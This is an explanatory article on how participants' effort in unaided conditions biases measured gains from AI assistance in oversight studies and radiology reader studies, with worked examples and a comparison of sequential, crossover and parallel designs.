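# Measuring the effect of AI assistance when people know their unaided judgments will be compared

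## What a study of AI assistance compares

People who check the work of AI systems increasingly get help from other AI systems, which look for errors such as false sentences in a summary or bugs in a program. To learn whether this help makes people more accurate, researchers compare the judgments people make with and without it. Participants usually know about the comparison, which can change how hard they try, especially when they work alone.

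Suppose an overseer (a person who judges whether an AI's output is correct or acceptable) checks ten AI-written answers to science questions, four of which contain an error. She marks each answer right or wrong on her own, then reads comments from an AI critic, a model that points out possible mistakes, and marks the answer again. She knows the researchers will report both scores. She judges six of the ten answers correctly alone and eight with the critic. The measured gain, accuracy with assistance minus accuracy without it, is 20 percentage points.

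Her score of six without the critic is a product of the experiment, just as her eight with the critic is. It depends on which answers the researchers picked, how long she had, what they paid her for, what she expected to happen next and how much effort she put in. Her effort alone can change the measured gain, even if the critic stays the same. Perhaps she skimmed because the critic would catch what she missed, and would have scored seven with ordinary care. Then half of the measured gain comes from her skimming. Or perhaps she tried unusually hard, to show that she could manage without the critic, and would ordinarily have scored five. Then the study underestimates how much the critic helps.

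### Three designs for the same ten answers

In a sequential design, the overseer judges each answer twice before moving to the next. She reads the answer, records her unaided judgment, sees the critic's comments, and then keeps or changes her judgment. With ten answers, one sitting produces ten unaided judgments and ten assisted ones. Because the same person judges the same answer both ways, minutes apart, differences in skill between people don't affect the comparison.

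When a participant gives her unaided judgment, she knows that she will then get AI assistance and can change her answer. She will also almost certainly realize that the two judgments will be compared, since she has to enter a verdict twice.

People in these studies may have little reason to get their unaided judgment right. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people sort 50 blurred images each into 16 categories. They picked a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if it differed from their own choice. A $5 bonus depended on the final answer in one randomly drawn round, so a wrong first answer didn't affect the bonus if the person then switched to the right one. In the control group, 46.8% of first answers and 80.9% of final answers were correct, a measured gain of 34 points. Paying for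 first answers probably wouldn't have raised the first figure by much, because Almog chose a task on which extra effort helps little, and people who spent longer on an image were slightly less accurate. An extra minute may well improve accuracy when the task is to check an AI's argument for errors.

Researchers often choose this order to protect the first judgment. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project in which people and language models labelled text in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own initial judgment, so that it could not anchor them. But knowing that the AI's answer is coming could still affect a person's first judgment.

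A crossover design puts the two conditions in separate sessions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the usual form in its guidance for companies that test image-reading software, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). Applied to the ten answers, it works like this:

1. The researchers split the answers at random into two halves, say 1 to 5 and 6 to 10.
2. In the first session the overseer judges answers 1 to 5 alone, and answers 6 to 10 with the critic's comments on the screen from the start.
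3. A washout follows, an interval meant to let her memory of the answers fade. FDA recommends at least four weeks.
4. In the second session she judges answers 1 to 5 with the critic and answers 6 to 10 alone.

The researchers again have ten judgments of each kind. If the participant slept badly before one session, that affects five unaided and five assisted judgments, so the effect largely cancels out when the two kinds are compared. This design adds noise, because a person who judges the same answer twice, weeks apart, will sometimes disagree with herself for reasons unrelated to the critic.

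When she judges answer 3 alone, she knows that she will get no help that day and that her verdict will stand, so she has no reason to save her effort for a second attempt. She knows that the two conditions are being compared, because she works under both within the hour. If the researchers have explained the whole plan, she also knows that she will judge answer 3 again in a month with the critic's help.

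With parallel groups, different people work under each condition. Ten overseers judge all ten answers alone, and ten others judge them with the critic. Nobody judges an answer twice, so memory of an earlier judgment can't affect a later one. Whether the unaided overseers know about the comparison depends on what the researchers told them. If the consent form mentions an AI assistant and none appears, they can work out that they are in the control group. If the form doesn't mention one, their task is as close to ordinary unaided work as any of these designs gets.

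The drawback of comparing separate groups is that people differ, so the study needs enough of them for the differences to average out. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of people who fact-check AI-written sentences, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) divided a pool of online workers into ten groups. One group worked without AI help, and the other nine each received a different form of it. The groups averaged about 72 people. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure, unaided accuracy was 69.3%. The best form of help, which showed search results and quoted evidence but no verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. Because the gain was only four points, even a modest change in the unaided group's effort could matter.

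The choice of design determines whether participants will receive AI help after giving an unaided judgment. It has less effect on how they are paid and what they are told. Researchers running a sequential study could pay participants for both answers, and researchers running parallel groups could tell all participants that aided and unaided judgments will be compared.

### Reader studies, and why medicine met the problem first

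In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same medical images under two or more conditions, for example with and without software that marks suspicious spots. The radiologist makes the decision, so a regulator wants to know whether the radiologist decides better with the software. The US regulation on software that helps assess possible cancers, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, requires test results showing that the device "improves reader performance". Companies have therefore had to show, for years, a difference between clinicians' scores with and without the device.

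The demand still applies. In April 2026 FDA denied a petition to exempt some of this software from review before sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices of all kinds in 2025, according to *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* in AuntMinnie.

A company in this position benefits from a low unaided score, whether or not anyone intended it. FDA warns in its guidance that a reader in a sequential study may "undercall" the unaided reading, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. To counter this, FDA suggests withholding the software's output on some randomly chosen cases. It also points out that readers know no patient's care depends on their answers, unaided or assisted.

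Reader studies tend to be small, so each reader's effort has a larger effect on the average. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review of 51 such studies, found a median of six readers. If one of six readers makes less effort on the unaided cases and scores 12 points lower as a result, the group's unaided average falls by two points.

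Some studies also combine these designs, and a washout period does not always separate unaided from aided readings. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a recent chest X-ray study, six radiologists read every image without software and then, in the same sitting, with one of two versions of a detection program. A month later they repeated the process with the other version. The month separated the two versions, but both times the radiologists made their unaided readings when they were about to see the software's marks.

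Medical studies seldom report plain accuracy. They use three other measures:

- Sensitivity is the probability that a reader calls a case positive when the disease is present.
- Specificity is the probability that a reader calls a case negative when the disease is absent.
- The area under the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) sums up how well a reader's ratings separate diseased from healthy cases across all possible cut-offs, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

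Sensitivity and specificity apply directly to the ten answers. Sensitivity is the share of the four faulty answers that the overseer flags, and specificity is the share of the six sound ones that she passes. The choice of measure matters for questions of effort, because a reader who looks less carefully will tend to do worse on all three measures, while one who becomes more reluctant to flag anything doubtful will lose sensitivity and gain specificity, and the area under the curve may not change.

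### Why oversight research reports gains

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check alone. In debate, one such method, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge, who is either a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong.

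A judge's final accuracy alone is little evidence of how much a method such as debate helped, because a judge who scores 90% after a debate may have known 90% of the answers beforehand. For this reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked their judges for an answer both before and after the debate. Debate is also meant to add to what a judge can do by evaluating an answer in isolation, a contrast that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) draws, so a study needs a baseline to measure what debate adds. The baseline can be a judge with no help or one with less help, such as a judge in a consultancy.

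The experiment by Carro and colleagues also shows how much the starting point can matter. Their human judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate on it, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of 16.3 points. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the other four groups scored between 50.5% and 52% before seeing any arguments. Against a start in that range, the same 57.6% would be a gain of six or seven points, less than half of the reported gain. Nothing suggests that the debate judges were holding back on their first answers, and in groups of about a hundred people a low start can be luck.

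### Effort, and what can pass for it

Sometimes an overseer changes her effort deliberately. She might not reread answer 4 because the critic will look at it anyway, or she might reread it three times because she wants to beat the critic. People adjust their work to what they expect to happen to it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants wrote captions for a bonus, some expecting a human to grade them and others expecting ChatGPT. Those who expected a human wrote better captions, even by ChatGPT's grades, and pasted in text about half as often (10.4% against 20.1%).

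An announcement does not always have this effect on unaided work. Almog told half of the participants that a researcher would review their use of the AI with them on a video call and compare it with the average. They followed the AI less often, but the accuracy of their first answers and the time they spent on them did not change significantly. However, the announced comparison was about their use of the AI, not how well they did alone.

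People can also change without noticing, as when their attention drops over a long session. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, describe the "vigilance decrement", a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity as people spend longer on a repetitive visual task. Taking part in research can alter behaviour too, which psychologists have long called the Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, collected nineteen studies designed to look for it. The effect seems to be real, but *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* reports that little is known with confidence about its size.

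Paying for unaided answers should discourage deliberate coasting, and a questionnaire might reveal it, but neither is likely to help much with a lapse of attention the overseer didn't notice.

Three other influences change the scores even when effort stays the same. One is memory. In a crossover study, an overseer who read the critic's comment on answer 7 in March may still remember it when she judges answer 7 alone in April. If she does, her unaided score goes up and the measured gain from assistance shrinks.

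Extra time has the opposite effect, making the assistance look more helpful than it is. A sequential design gives every case a second look, and FDA warns that the benefit of the added time may be confused with the benefit of the software. The overseer corrected two answers after reading the critic, but she might have corrected one or both after simply rereading them. Only adding a condition with a second look and no critic would show whether she would have.

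Practice can have a larger effect than either. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking task in several waves with the same pool of workers, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. By then, the search results and quoted evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the sentences where they had helped before. The researchers could see this because they measured unaided accuracy in each wave. If they had compared assisted workers in the third wave with unaided workers in the first, they could have mistaken the effect of practice for help from the AI.

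## How effort without the AI changes the measured gain

A company that gives its overseers an AI critic wants to know how much more accurate they will be on an ordinary working day than they would have been without it. Write $A_1$ for accuracy with the AI, $A_0$ for accuracy without it, and $e$ for effort, which here covers time, attention and willingness to commit to an answer. A star marks the effort people make in real use. The gain the company cares about is then

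$$A_1(e_1^*) - A_0(e_0^*)$$

A study observes people at the effort they make in the study, so the measured gain is

$$A_1(e_1) - A_0(e_0)$$

The bias is the measured gain minus the gain in real use, which rearranges to

$$\text{bias} = [A_1(e_1) - A_1(e_1^*)] - [A_0(e_0) - A_0(e_0^*)]$$

The bias is the shift in accuracy with the AI minus the shift in accuracy without it. The overseer who skimmed scored six out of ten alone instead of seven, so her unaided accuracy shifted by minus 10 points. She scored eight out of ten with the critic. If she would score the same in real use, her assisted accuracy didn't shift, and the bias is plus 10 points.

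Overseers may also put in less effort in real use because they have the critic. This rightly lowers $A_1(e_1^*)$, because it is part of how the critic affects their work. The bias comes only from overseers behaving differently in the study than in real use.

If taking part in a study raises accuracy with and without the AI by the same amount, the measured gain is still right. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) argues that trials conventionally rely on this kind of additivity assumption, and that it is a problem in trials about behaviour. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but people can still react differently to learning whether they will get help. Equal increases are also unlikely when the AI has already caught some errors, because people taking extra care then have fewer left to correct.

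### Why people try harder or less hard alone

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of how access to AI affects people, lists ways such trials go wrong, two of which concern people who know they are working without the AI. In resentful demoralization, they become discouraged and make less effort, which inflates the measured gain. In compensatory rivalry, they work harder to prove they can match the people who have the AI, which shrinks the measured gain.

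Undercalling, which the FDA worries about in sequential designs, also inflates the measured gain, but it doesn't require resentment. An overseer may skim on her unaided pass because she knows the critic's comments are coming. Or she may read carefully but wait to flag a doubtful answer until the critic also finds fault with it.

Fear of looking incompetent should usually shrink the measured gain. A standard textbook, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), cites evidence that people worry when experts evaluate them and respond in ways they think will look competent. A radiologist who knows that colleagues will see her unaided score may read images more carefully without the software than she would on a busy shift. She has less reason to worry about her readings with the software, since she can share the blame for mistakes.

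Participants who want to please the experimenter can raise or lower the measured gain, depending on what they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists call the cues they use to guess this "demand characteristics". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of people who try harder with the AI because they believe they are expected to beat the control group, which inflates the gain by raising assisted accuracy. But participants who suspect that the researchers are studying over-reliance on AI might work harder alone and resist the AI's advice.

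People may also adjust their unaided effort to protect their jobs. Saretsky (1975) proposed in *The John Henry Effect* that members of a control group may perform atypically if they see an innovation as a threat to their job, salary, status or usual way of working. A fact-checker who expects the AI to replace her would want to do well alone. A contractor whose work depends on the company keeping the AI tool has the opposite incentive, because a poor unaided score makes the tool look worth paying for.

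### How good the evidence for these reactions is

Saretsky introduced the term "John Henry effect" for compensatory rivalry in 1972. John Henry is a railway worker in an American folk tale who races a steam drill, wins, and dies of the exertion. Saretsky applied the term to a US government experiment in which private firms taught pupils and were paid according to results. The experiment found no benefit over ordinary teaching, and Saretsky suggested that the ordinary teachers had tried harder than usual.

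The experiment that gave the John Henry effect its name is weak evidence for it. The economist David McKenzie reviews it in the World Bank's *Are John Henry Effects as Apocryphal as their Eponym?*. Maths scores in the control schools were quite a bit higher in the year of the experiment than in the two years before, and project directors said in interviews that the control teachers were "out to show that they could do a better job" than the outside firms. But McKenzie points out that other school reforms or an unusually good year group could also have raised the scores. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also concluded that the experiment did not provide a basis for reliably comparing contracting with ordinary teaching.

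Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell included both compensatory rivalry and resentful demoralization in their 1979 list of threats to validity, most of which Shadish and colleagues carried over into their textbook. The textbook treats the two reactions as threats to construct validity, meaning that researchers may misdescribe what they compared. If the unaided group is trying to beat the AI, the study measures a real difference, but it is wrong to call that group simply "people without AI". The 2026 guidelines put the same reactions under internal validity, the question of whether the AI caused the difference. The textbook's view fits the formula better, because $A_0(e_0)$ is a true accuracy at the effort people made, and the mistake is to report it as $A_0(e_0^*)$.

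McKenzie doubts that either reaction matters much. The best examples of demoralization he found were a programme for homeless drug users in Alabama, where cocaine relapse in the control group rose by 11 percent, and a job-training programme in Baltimore, where some rejected applicants may have stayed on welfare longer out of discouragement. He argues that missing out on a programme is usually a momentary disappointment, though he grants that researchers may not have looked hard enough.

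McKenzie's argument is weaker for studies of AI assistance. Researchers measure an overseer's accuracy within the hour, while any disappointment at not getting the critic is still fresh, even if she might forget it by next week. Undercalling also doesn't depend on disappointment. McKenzie's practical advice that people often don't need to know they are in the control group still applies, but researchers can follow it only with parallel groups, not in a sequential design.

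### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer working alone with ordinary care is right 70% of the time. With the AI, she corrects 40% of her errors and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Her accuracy with the AI is 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.82, so the true gain is 12 percentage points.

In the study, she puts less effort into her unaided answers, and their accuracy falls to 65%. In a sequential design, her final answer builds on her first one. If she reads the AI's comments but doesn't go back to what she skimmed, the AI corrects 40% of her errors, which are now more numerous, and her final accuracy is 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.79. Both scores have fallen, but the unaided score has fallen further, so the measured gain rises to 14 points.

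In a crossover design, the overseer makes her assisted judgments in a separate session, and in a parallel-group design, someone else makes them. In both designs, skimming in the unaided condition doesn't affect the assisted score, which stays at 82%, so the measured gain is 17 points. The table also includes the opposite case, an overseer who tries unusually hard when working alone.

| Unaided accuracy in the study | With AI, sequential | Measured gain | With AI, separate session | Measured gain |
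|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (less effort) | 79% | 14 points | 82% | 17 points |
| 70% (ordinary effort) | 82% | 12 points | 82% | 12 points |
| 75% (extra effort) | 85% | 10 points | 82% | 7 points |

More generally, if the AI corrects a fraction $c$ of errors and unaided accuracy slips by $d$ points, the measured gain rises by $c \times d$ in a sequential study and by the whole of $d$ in a crossover study, where the sessions are separate. With $c$ at 0.40, the slip would have to be two and a half times as large in a sequential study to cause the same bias. FDA's warning about undercalling concerns sequential designs, which give people a stronger reason to slip. Studies would have to measure which design has the larger bias in practice.

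The sequential figure of 14 points also depends on the overseer not rereading the answer properly once the comments appear. Someone who makes less effort at first because she expects a second chance may well reread it then. If she does, her final accuracy returns to 82% and the measured gain is 17 points, as with separate sessions.

The AI may also catch careless errors more easily than other errors. Suppose it leads her to correct 80% of the errors she made by skimming and, as before, 40% of the others. Her final accuracy is then 81% and the measured gain is 16 points, even without a fresh look.

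Real studies fall on both sides of the 40%. In Almog's image-sorting task, seeing the AI's recommendation removed a net 64% of the errors in people's first answers. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people with the best form of help made about 13% fewer errors than the unaided group. That study compared separate groups, so a five-point drop in the unaided group's accuracy would have more than doubled the measured gain of four points.

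### When effort depends on what people believe

*Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) studies trials in which participants choose how hard to work. It treats a trial as a principal-agent problem, which is what economists call a situation where one party depends on another's effort but can't observe it. The researcher depends on the participant, who makes an effort when she thinks she will benefit from it. Whether she expects to benefit depends on what she believes about the treatment.

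An overseer who thinks the critic is useless will glance at its comments and correct few errors, even if the comments are good. An overseer who trusts it may study the comments closely, which raises her assisted accuracy, or may stop checking for herself, which can lower it. The same critic can therefore produce different gains among people with different beliefs about it. Even a perfectly randomized trial among sceptics may not predict how much the critic will help once people have learned how useful it is.

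In a selective trial, participants influence their chance of getting the treatment, for example by stating how much they would pay for it, and a lottery then decides who gets it. Among people who gave the same answer, chance alone determines who gets the treatment, so researchers can fairly compare those who got it with those who didn't. Researchers can also see whether the effect differs between people who expect a lot from the treatment and people who expect little.

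A later paper uses a simpler method, in which the researchers set the chances themselves and tell participants what they are. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, start from this equation for a person's outcome, leaving random error aside:

$$Y = \alpha + \tau E_T + b E_B + \tau b E_I$$

Here $\alpha$ is the outcome without treatment or any change in behaviour, and $\tau$ is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The variable $b$, from 0 to 1, is how much a person changes her behaviour because she expects treatment. $E_T$ is the effect of the treatment alone, $E_B$ is the effect of the changed behaviour alone, and $E_I$ is the extra effect of having both.

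Their example is an imaginary antidepressant that helps only people who go out and socialize. When patients have a 50% chance of getting the drug, they stay at home and the trial finds no effect. When the chance is 75%, they go out more and the trial finds an effect.

In a blind trial nobody knows who got the drug, so $b$ is the same in both groups and the difference between them is $E_T + bE_I$. The effect of behaviour alone cancels out. It doesn't cancel in a study of AI assistance, because an overseer can see whether she has the critic's comments. If behaviour changes by $b_1$ among people with the AI and by $b_0$ among people without it, the difference becomes

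$$E_T + b_1 E_I + (b_1 - b_0)E_B$$

The last term is the part of the gain that comes only from people behaving differently in the two conditions. Compensatory rivalry and resentful demoralization both affect this term.

Chassang and colleagues propose a two-by-two trial to separate the effect of treatment from the effect of behaviour. Researchers assign people at random to a high or a low chance of treatment, tell them the chance, and then run an ordinary blind trial within each group. Among people who got no treatment, the difference between the high-chance and low-chance groups shows the effect of behaviour alone. If the treatment has a larger effect in the high-chance group, treatment and behaviour interact.

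Nobody had run such a trial, so the paper compares six existing antidepressant trials in which the chance of getting the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. Patients with a higher chance were less likely to drop out, whether or not they got the drug. For paroxetine, neither the drug nor behaviour had a clear effect alone, but together they reduced depression by 3.4 points on a 40-point scale. For imipramine, a higher chance of getting the drug was associated with a 5.1-point improvement even among patients on placebo, and there was no interaction between the drug and behaviour. The paper acknowledges that these results are only suggestive, because differences between the trials' patients could explain them.

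To adapt the idea to oversight, researchers could tell half of the overseers that they will very probably see the critic's comments after giving their own answer, and the other half that they very probably won't. Any difference in unaided accuracy between the halves would be an effect of expecting help, since nobody would have seen any comments yet.

Suppose the results matched the worked example, with overseers who expect help scoring 65% alone and 79% with the critic, and those who don't scoring 70% and 82%. The critic's measured gain would be two points larger among those who expect help, but their final accuracy would be three points lower. With an antidepressant, it makes sense to attribute an interaction like this to the drug, because patients couldn't get the extra benefit without it. Here, the gain is two points larger only because the overseers left more errors for the critic to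 correct.

### How hard the unaided group should try

One response is to make the unaided condition as strong as possible, with generous pay for correct answers and plenty of time. There is a good case for this in scalable oversight research. If overseers could match their assisted score by rereading the answer twice, the AI is usefully saving them labour but isn't extending what they can judge. A gain over people's best unaided work is also hard to attribute to undercalling or demoralization, since both involve holding back.

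But ordinary working effort is the relevant baseline for predicting how much a tool will help in real use, and so for deciding whether to adopt it. Few people can keep up their best effort over thousands of answers. If a company turned down the critic because well-paid volunteers did nearly as well without it, its own overseers would go on working at their usual level, with no critic to catch their mistakes.

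Whichever level of effort researchers choose, they need to use it in both conditions. Suppose the overseer in the worked example can reach 80% alone when a large bonus depends on it. If the critic again leads her to correct 40% of her remaining errors, she reaches 88% with the same bonus. The critic's gain is 12 points at ordinary effort and 8 points at best effort. If the researchers pay the bonus only for unaided answers, they will compare 82% with 80% and report a gain of 2 points. If they pay it only for assisted answers, they will compare 88% with 70% and report a gain of 18 points.

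The 2-point comparison is useful for judging whether the critic achieves more than paying people to try harder. It is misleading only as an estimate of how much the critic adds when people's effort stays the same.

Ordinary effort is harder to determine than best effort because it differs between workplaces. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging how long people spend on each task, how much of that time they are active, and how often they revise their work. Researchers could compare these logs with records from people's normal jobs. But time is a crude measure of effort, and in Almog's task extra time wasn't associated with better answers.

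The guidelines also recommend testing people before telling them who will get the AI. Nobody can feel rivalry or resentment about their assignment yet, so if the unaided group's accuracy later changes, either reaction could be the cause, though practice could be too, as in the fact-checking study.

A study can report both baselines by randomly assigning people to ordinary or high pay for accuracy and testing each group with and without the AI. Medicine similarly distinguishes efficacy, how well a treatment works under favourable conditions, from effectiveness, how well it works in ordinary practice. Under medical guidelines, researchers should state in the abstract which kind of trial they ran.

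A study can measure both gains without many more participants, but it needs many more to show that the gains differ. By the guidelines' estimate, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. A small study could therefore find a gain of 12 points at ordinary effort and 8 at best effort, yet be unable to rule out that the true gains are equal.

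## Reader studies that tested sequential against crossover designs

Researchers can test whether people work differently when they expect help by having them judge the same cases alone twice, once just before the help and once in a separate session without it. If radiologists undercall because they know software will follow, their unaided scores should be lower just before the software than in the separate session.

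Few studies have collected both kinds of unaided reading, although sequential studies are common. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a systematic review of AI in chest imaging, includes 20 of them. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) compares the two designs in the most detail. It analyses two large studies of software that marks suspicious spots on images. In one, three radiologists looked for lung nodules (small growths) on the chest X-rays of 200 patients. In the other, 19 readers looked for polyps on the CT colonography images (scans of the colon) of 100 patients.

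The result was the opposite of what undercalling predicts. Readers tended to do slightly better alone when the software was about to follow.

### Two baselines for one assisted score

The colonography trial, described in Cardiovascular Business' news report *Radiology*, included 100 patients, 52 of whom had polyps of at least 6 millimetres. Each reader interpreted 50 cases with the software and 50 without it, in two sessions 27 to 58 days apart. In the cases with software, readers gave an unaided answer before they saw its marks. Obuchowski and colleagues could therefore subtract two unaided scores from the same assisted score, one from these first answers and one from the cases read without software.

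The table gives the results for colonography. Segment sensitivity is the share of polyp-containing colon segments that readers flagged, and patient sensitivity is the share of patients with polyps whom readers flagged. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true gains that fit the data.

| Measure | Alone, separate session | Alone, just before the software | With the software | Gain over separate session | Gain over sequential reading |
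|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment sensitivity | 46.5% | 48.7% | 51.7% | 5.2 points (1.2 to 9.3) | 3.0 points (1.5 to 4.6) |
| Patient sensitivity | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% | 5.5 points (1.5 to 9.7) | 3.4 points (1.5 to 5.4) |
| Patient specificity | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% | −2.5 points (−5.1 to 0.02) | −1.3 points (−2.5 to −0.2) |
| Area under the curve, by patient | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.016 (−0.002 to 0.034) | 0.011 (0.0003 to 0.022) |

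The software raised segment sensitivity by 5.2 or 3.0 percentage points, depending on which unaided reading is the baseline. The assisted score is 51.7% in both comparisons, so the gains differ only because the two unaided scores are 2.2 points apart, which is about two-fifths of the larger gain.

Readers who expected the software found more polyps without it, but they also raised more false alarms, and the area under the curve rose by only 0.005. They seem mostly to have become more willing to flag findings, with at most a small improvement in telling diseased patients from healthy ones. If they had undercalled, in the sense of holding back doubtful findings, they would have found fewer polyps and raised fewer false alarms.

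Compensatory rivalry could explain this, if readers wanted to find the polyps before the software did. Readers may instead have learned from the software as they went along. Someone who has just seen the software mark a fold in the colon of patient 12 may be quicker to flag a similar fold in patient 13. Such learning would fit the scores in every row of the table, where the score just before readers used the software lies between the score in the separate session and the score with the software. The unaided readings in a sequential design would then already reflect some of the software's help. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't record the reasons for readers' answers.

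Readers also differed from each other slightly more in the sequential design, with larger between-reader variance on eight of the nine measures that Obuchowski and colleagues report for the two studies. This would be expected if some people try harder when they know software help is coming and others try less hard, in which case the average would understate how much individuals react. But the differences in variance are small (e.g. 0.0123 against 0.0107 for segment sensitivity), and with so few readers they could easily be noise.

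### How much bias "similar" leaves room for

*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* concludes that the estimated effect of the software is similar in both designs, and that the sequential design may save researchers time and money. Against both baselines, the software raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. The unaided scores differed by two points or less on most measures, and the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap almost completely. A regulator who only wants to know whether the software helps readers find more polyps would get the same answer from either design.

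Gains of 5.2 and 3.0 are not very similar for someone who wants to know how large the gain is. Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that the designs agree, because the bias depends on the difference between the gains, and each interval describes the uncertainty about only one of them.

The published standard errors are 1.93 points for the crossover gain and 0.74 points for the sequential gain. The standard error of the 2.2-point difference between the two gains depends on how strongly the estimates are correlated, but it can't be less than 1.93 − 0.74 = 1.19 points. With 19 readers, a 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on each side, so even the narrowest possible interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.7 points.

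That interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes 4.7 points, which would be nearly the whole crossover gain, so the data are compatible both with no bias and with a bias that masks most of the software's effect.

To show that the bias is negligible, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they first decide how much bias they can tolerate and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were one point in either direction, the interval would have to shrink from at least 2.5 points on each side to less than one. That would take more than six times as much data, because precision improves with the square root of the amount of data. Even then, the test would succeed only if the true difference were close to zero.

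The chest X-ray study provides even less evidence about bias. The area under the curve was 0.727 when radiologists read alone in a separate session, 0.737 when they read alone just before using the software, and 0.740 when they used it. The gain was 0.013 in the crossover comparison and 0.003 in the sequential one, but the interval for the crossover gain runs from −0.091 to 0.116. With three radiologists, the study couldn't establish whether the software helped, let alone whether the choice of baseline mattered.

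### Earlier comparisons of the two designs

Kobayashi (1996), in *Effect of a Computer-Aided Diagnosis Scheme on Radiologists Performance*, tested both designs with 16 radiologists, half of them residents, who looked for lung nodules on 120 radiographs. Unlike the colonography trial, this experiment produced a separate assisted score for each design. With separate sessions, the area under the curve rose from 0.894 without the software to 0.940 with it. In the sequential test, it rose from 0.906 to 0.948.

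The gains were close, at 0.046 in the crossover test and 0.042 in the sequential test. Both scores were higher in the sequential test, the unaided one by 0.012 and the assisted one by 0.008. Practice, familiarity with the images or extra care could have raised both. Whatever the cause, its effect mostly cancelled out when Kobayashi subtracted the unaided score from the assisted one.

| Study | Readers and cases | Alone, separate session | Alone, just before the software | Gain over separate session | Gain in sequential design |
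|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi, lung nodules | 16 readers, 120 radiographs | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Obuchowski and colleagues, lung nodules | 3 readers, 200 patients | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Obuchowski and colleagues, colonography | 19 readers, 100 patients | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

In all three comparisons, the unaided area is higher when readers make their judgments just before using the software, and the sequential design gives the smaller gain. This is a weak reason to doubt that undercalling is a large problem in studies like these. If the design made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all lean the same way a quarter of the time. Undercalling could also be real but smaller than an opposite effect, such as rivalry or learning from the software's marks.

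In *Independent versus Sequential Reading in ROC Studies of Computer-Assist Modalities*, Beiden and colleagues (2002) reported that the total variability of readers' results was roughly the same in both designs. They also found no significant difference in the size of the effect.

### A comparison with only one unaided reading

A later Dutch experiment is larger but has a gap that matters here. Five radiologists and three residents examined 300 chest radiographs, 111 of them with a single lung nodule. The aid was a bone-suppressed image, a copy of the radiograph in which software has faded out the ribs so that nodules stand out. The software does not mark suspected nodules or judge whether one is present. Readers scored how suspicious a region looked from 0 to 100.

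Each reader scored every radiograph four times in the relevant conditions:

1. On the original radiograph alone, with an area under the curve of 0.827.
2. Immediately afterwards, with the bone-suppressed image added, 0.868.
3. In a separate session at least a week before or after, with the bone-suppressed image available from the start, 0.847.
4. Five months later, again with the bone-suppressed image from the start, 0.862.

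The measured gain was 0.041 in the sequential design, 0.020 in the earlier separate session, and 0.035 in the separate session after five months. All eight readers improved in the sequential design and in the session after five months, but only five improved in the earlier separate session, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. The researchers found no significant difference between any of the assisted readings and concluded that the design had not affected the result.

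But there was only one unaided reading, and readers made it knowing that the bone-suppressed image would come next. All three gains are measured from that reading's 0.827, so if readers made less effort on it, all three are too large by the same amount, and comparing them can't reveal the error. The researchers acknowledged that they had not designed the study to test readers' vigilance. Testing it would have required a second unaided reading in a separate session or, as they also suggested, hiding from readers whether the aid would follow.

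They nevertheless thought that bias from vigilance could be ignored, because two earlier studies had included both kinds of unaided reading and found similar gains with each. One was Kobayashi's, and the other was a company's study for FDA approval of a lung-nodule detector. That is a lot to conclude from two studies, neither of which had to show that the designs differed by less than a stated limit.

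The experiment does give a useful measure of how much results vary by chance. In the third and fourth readings, the same people read the same radiographs with the same aid, yet the area under the curve differed by 0.015, more than a third of the largest gain in the study. A bias of about 0.01 from readers' effort would be undetectable amid variation of this size.

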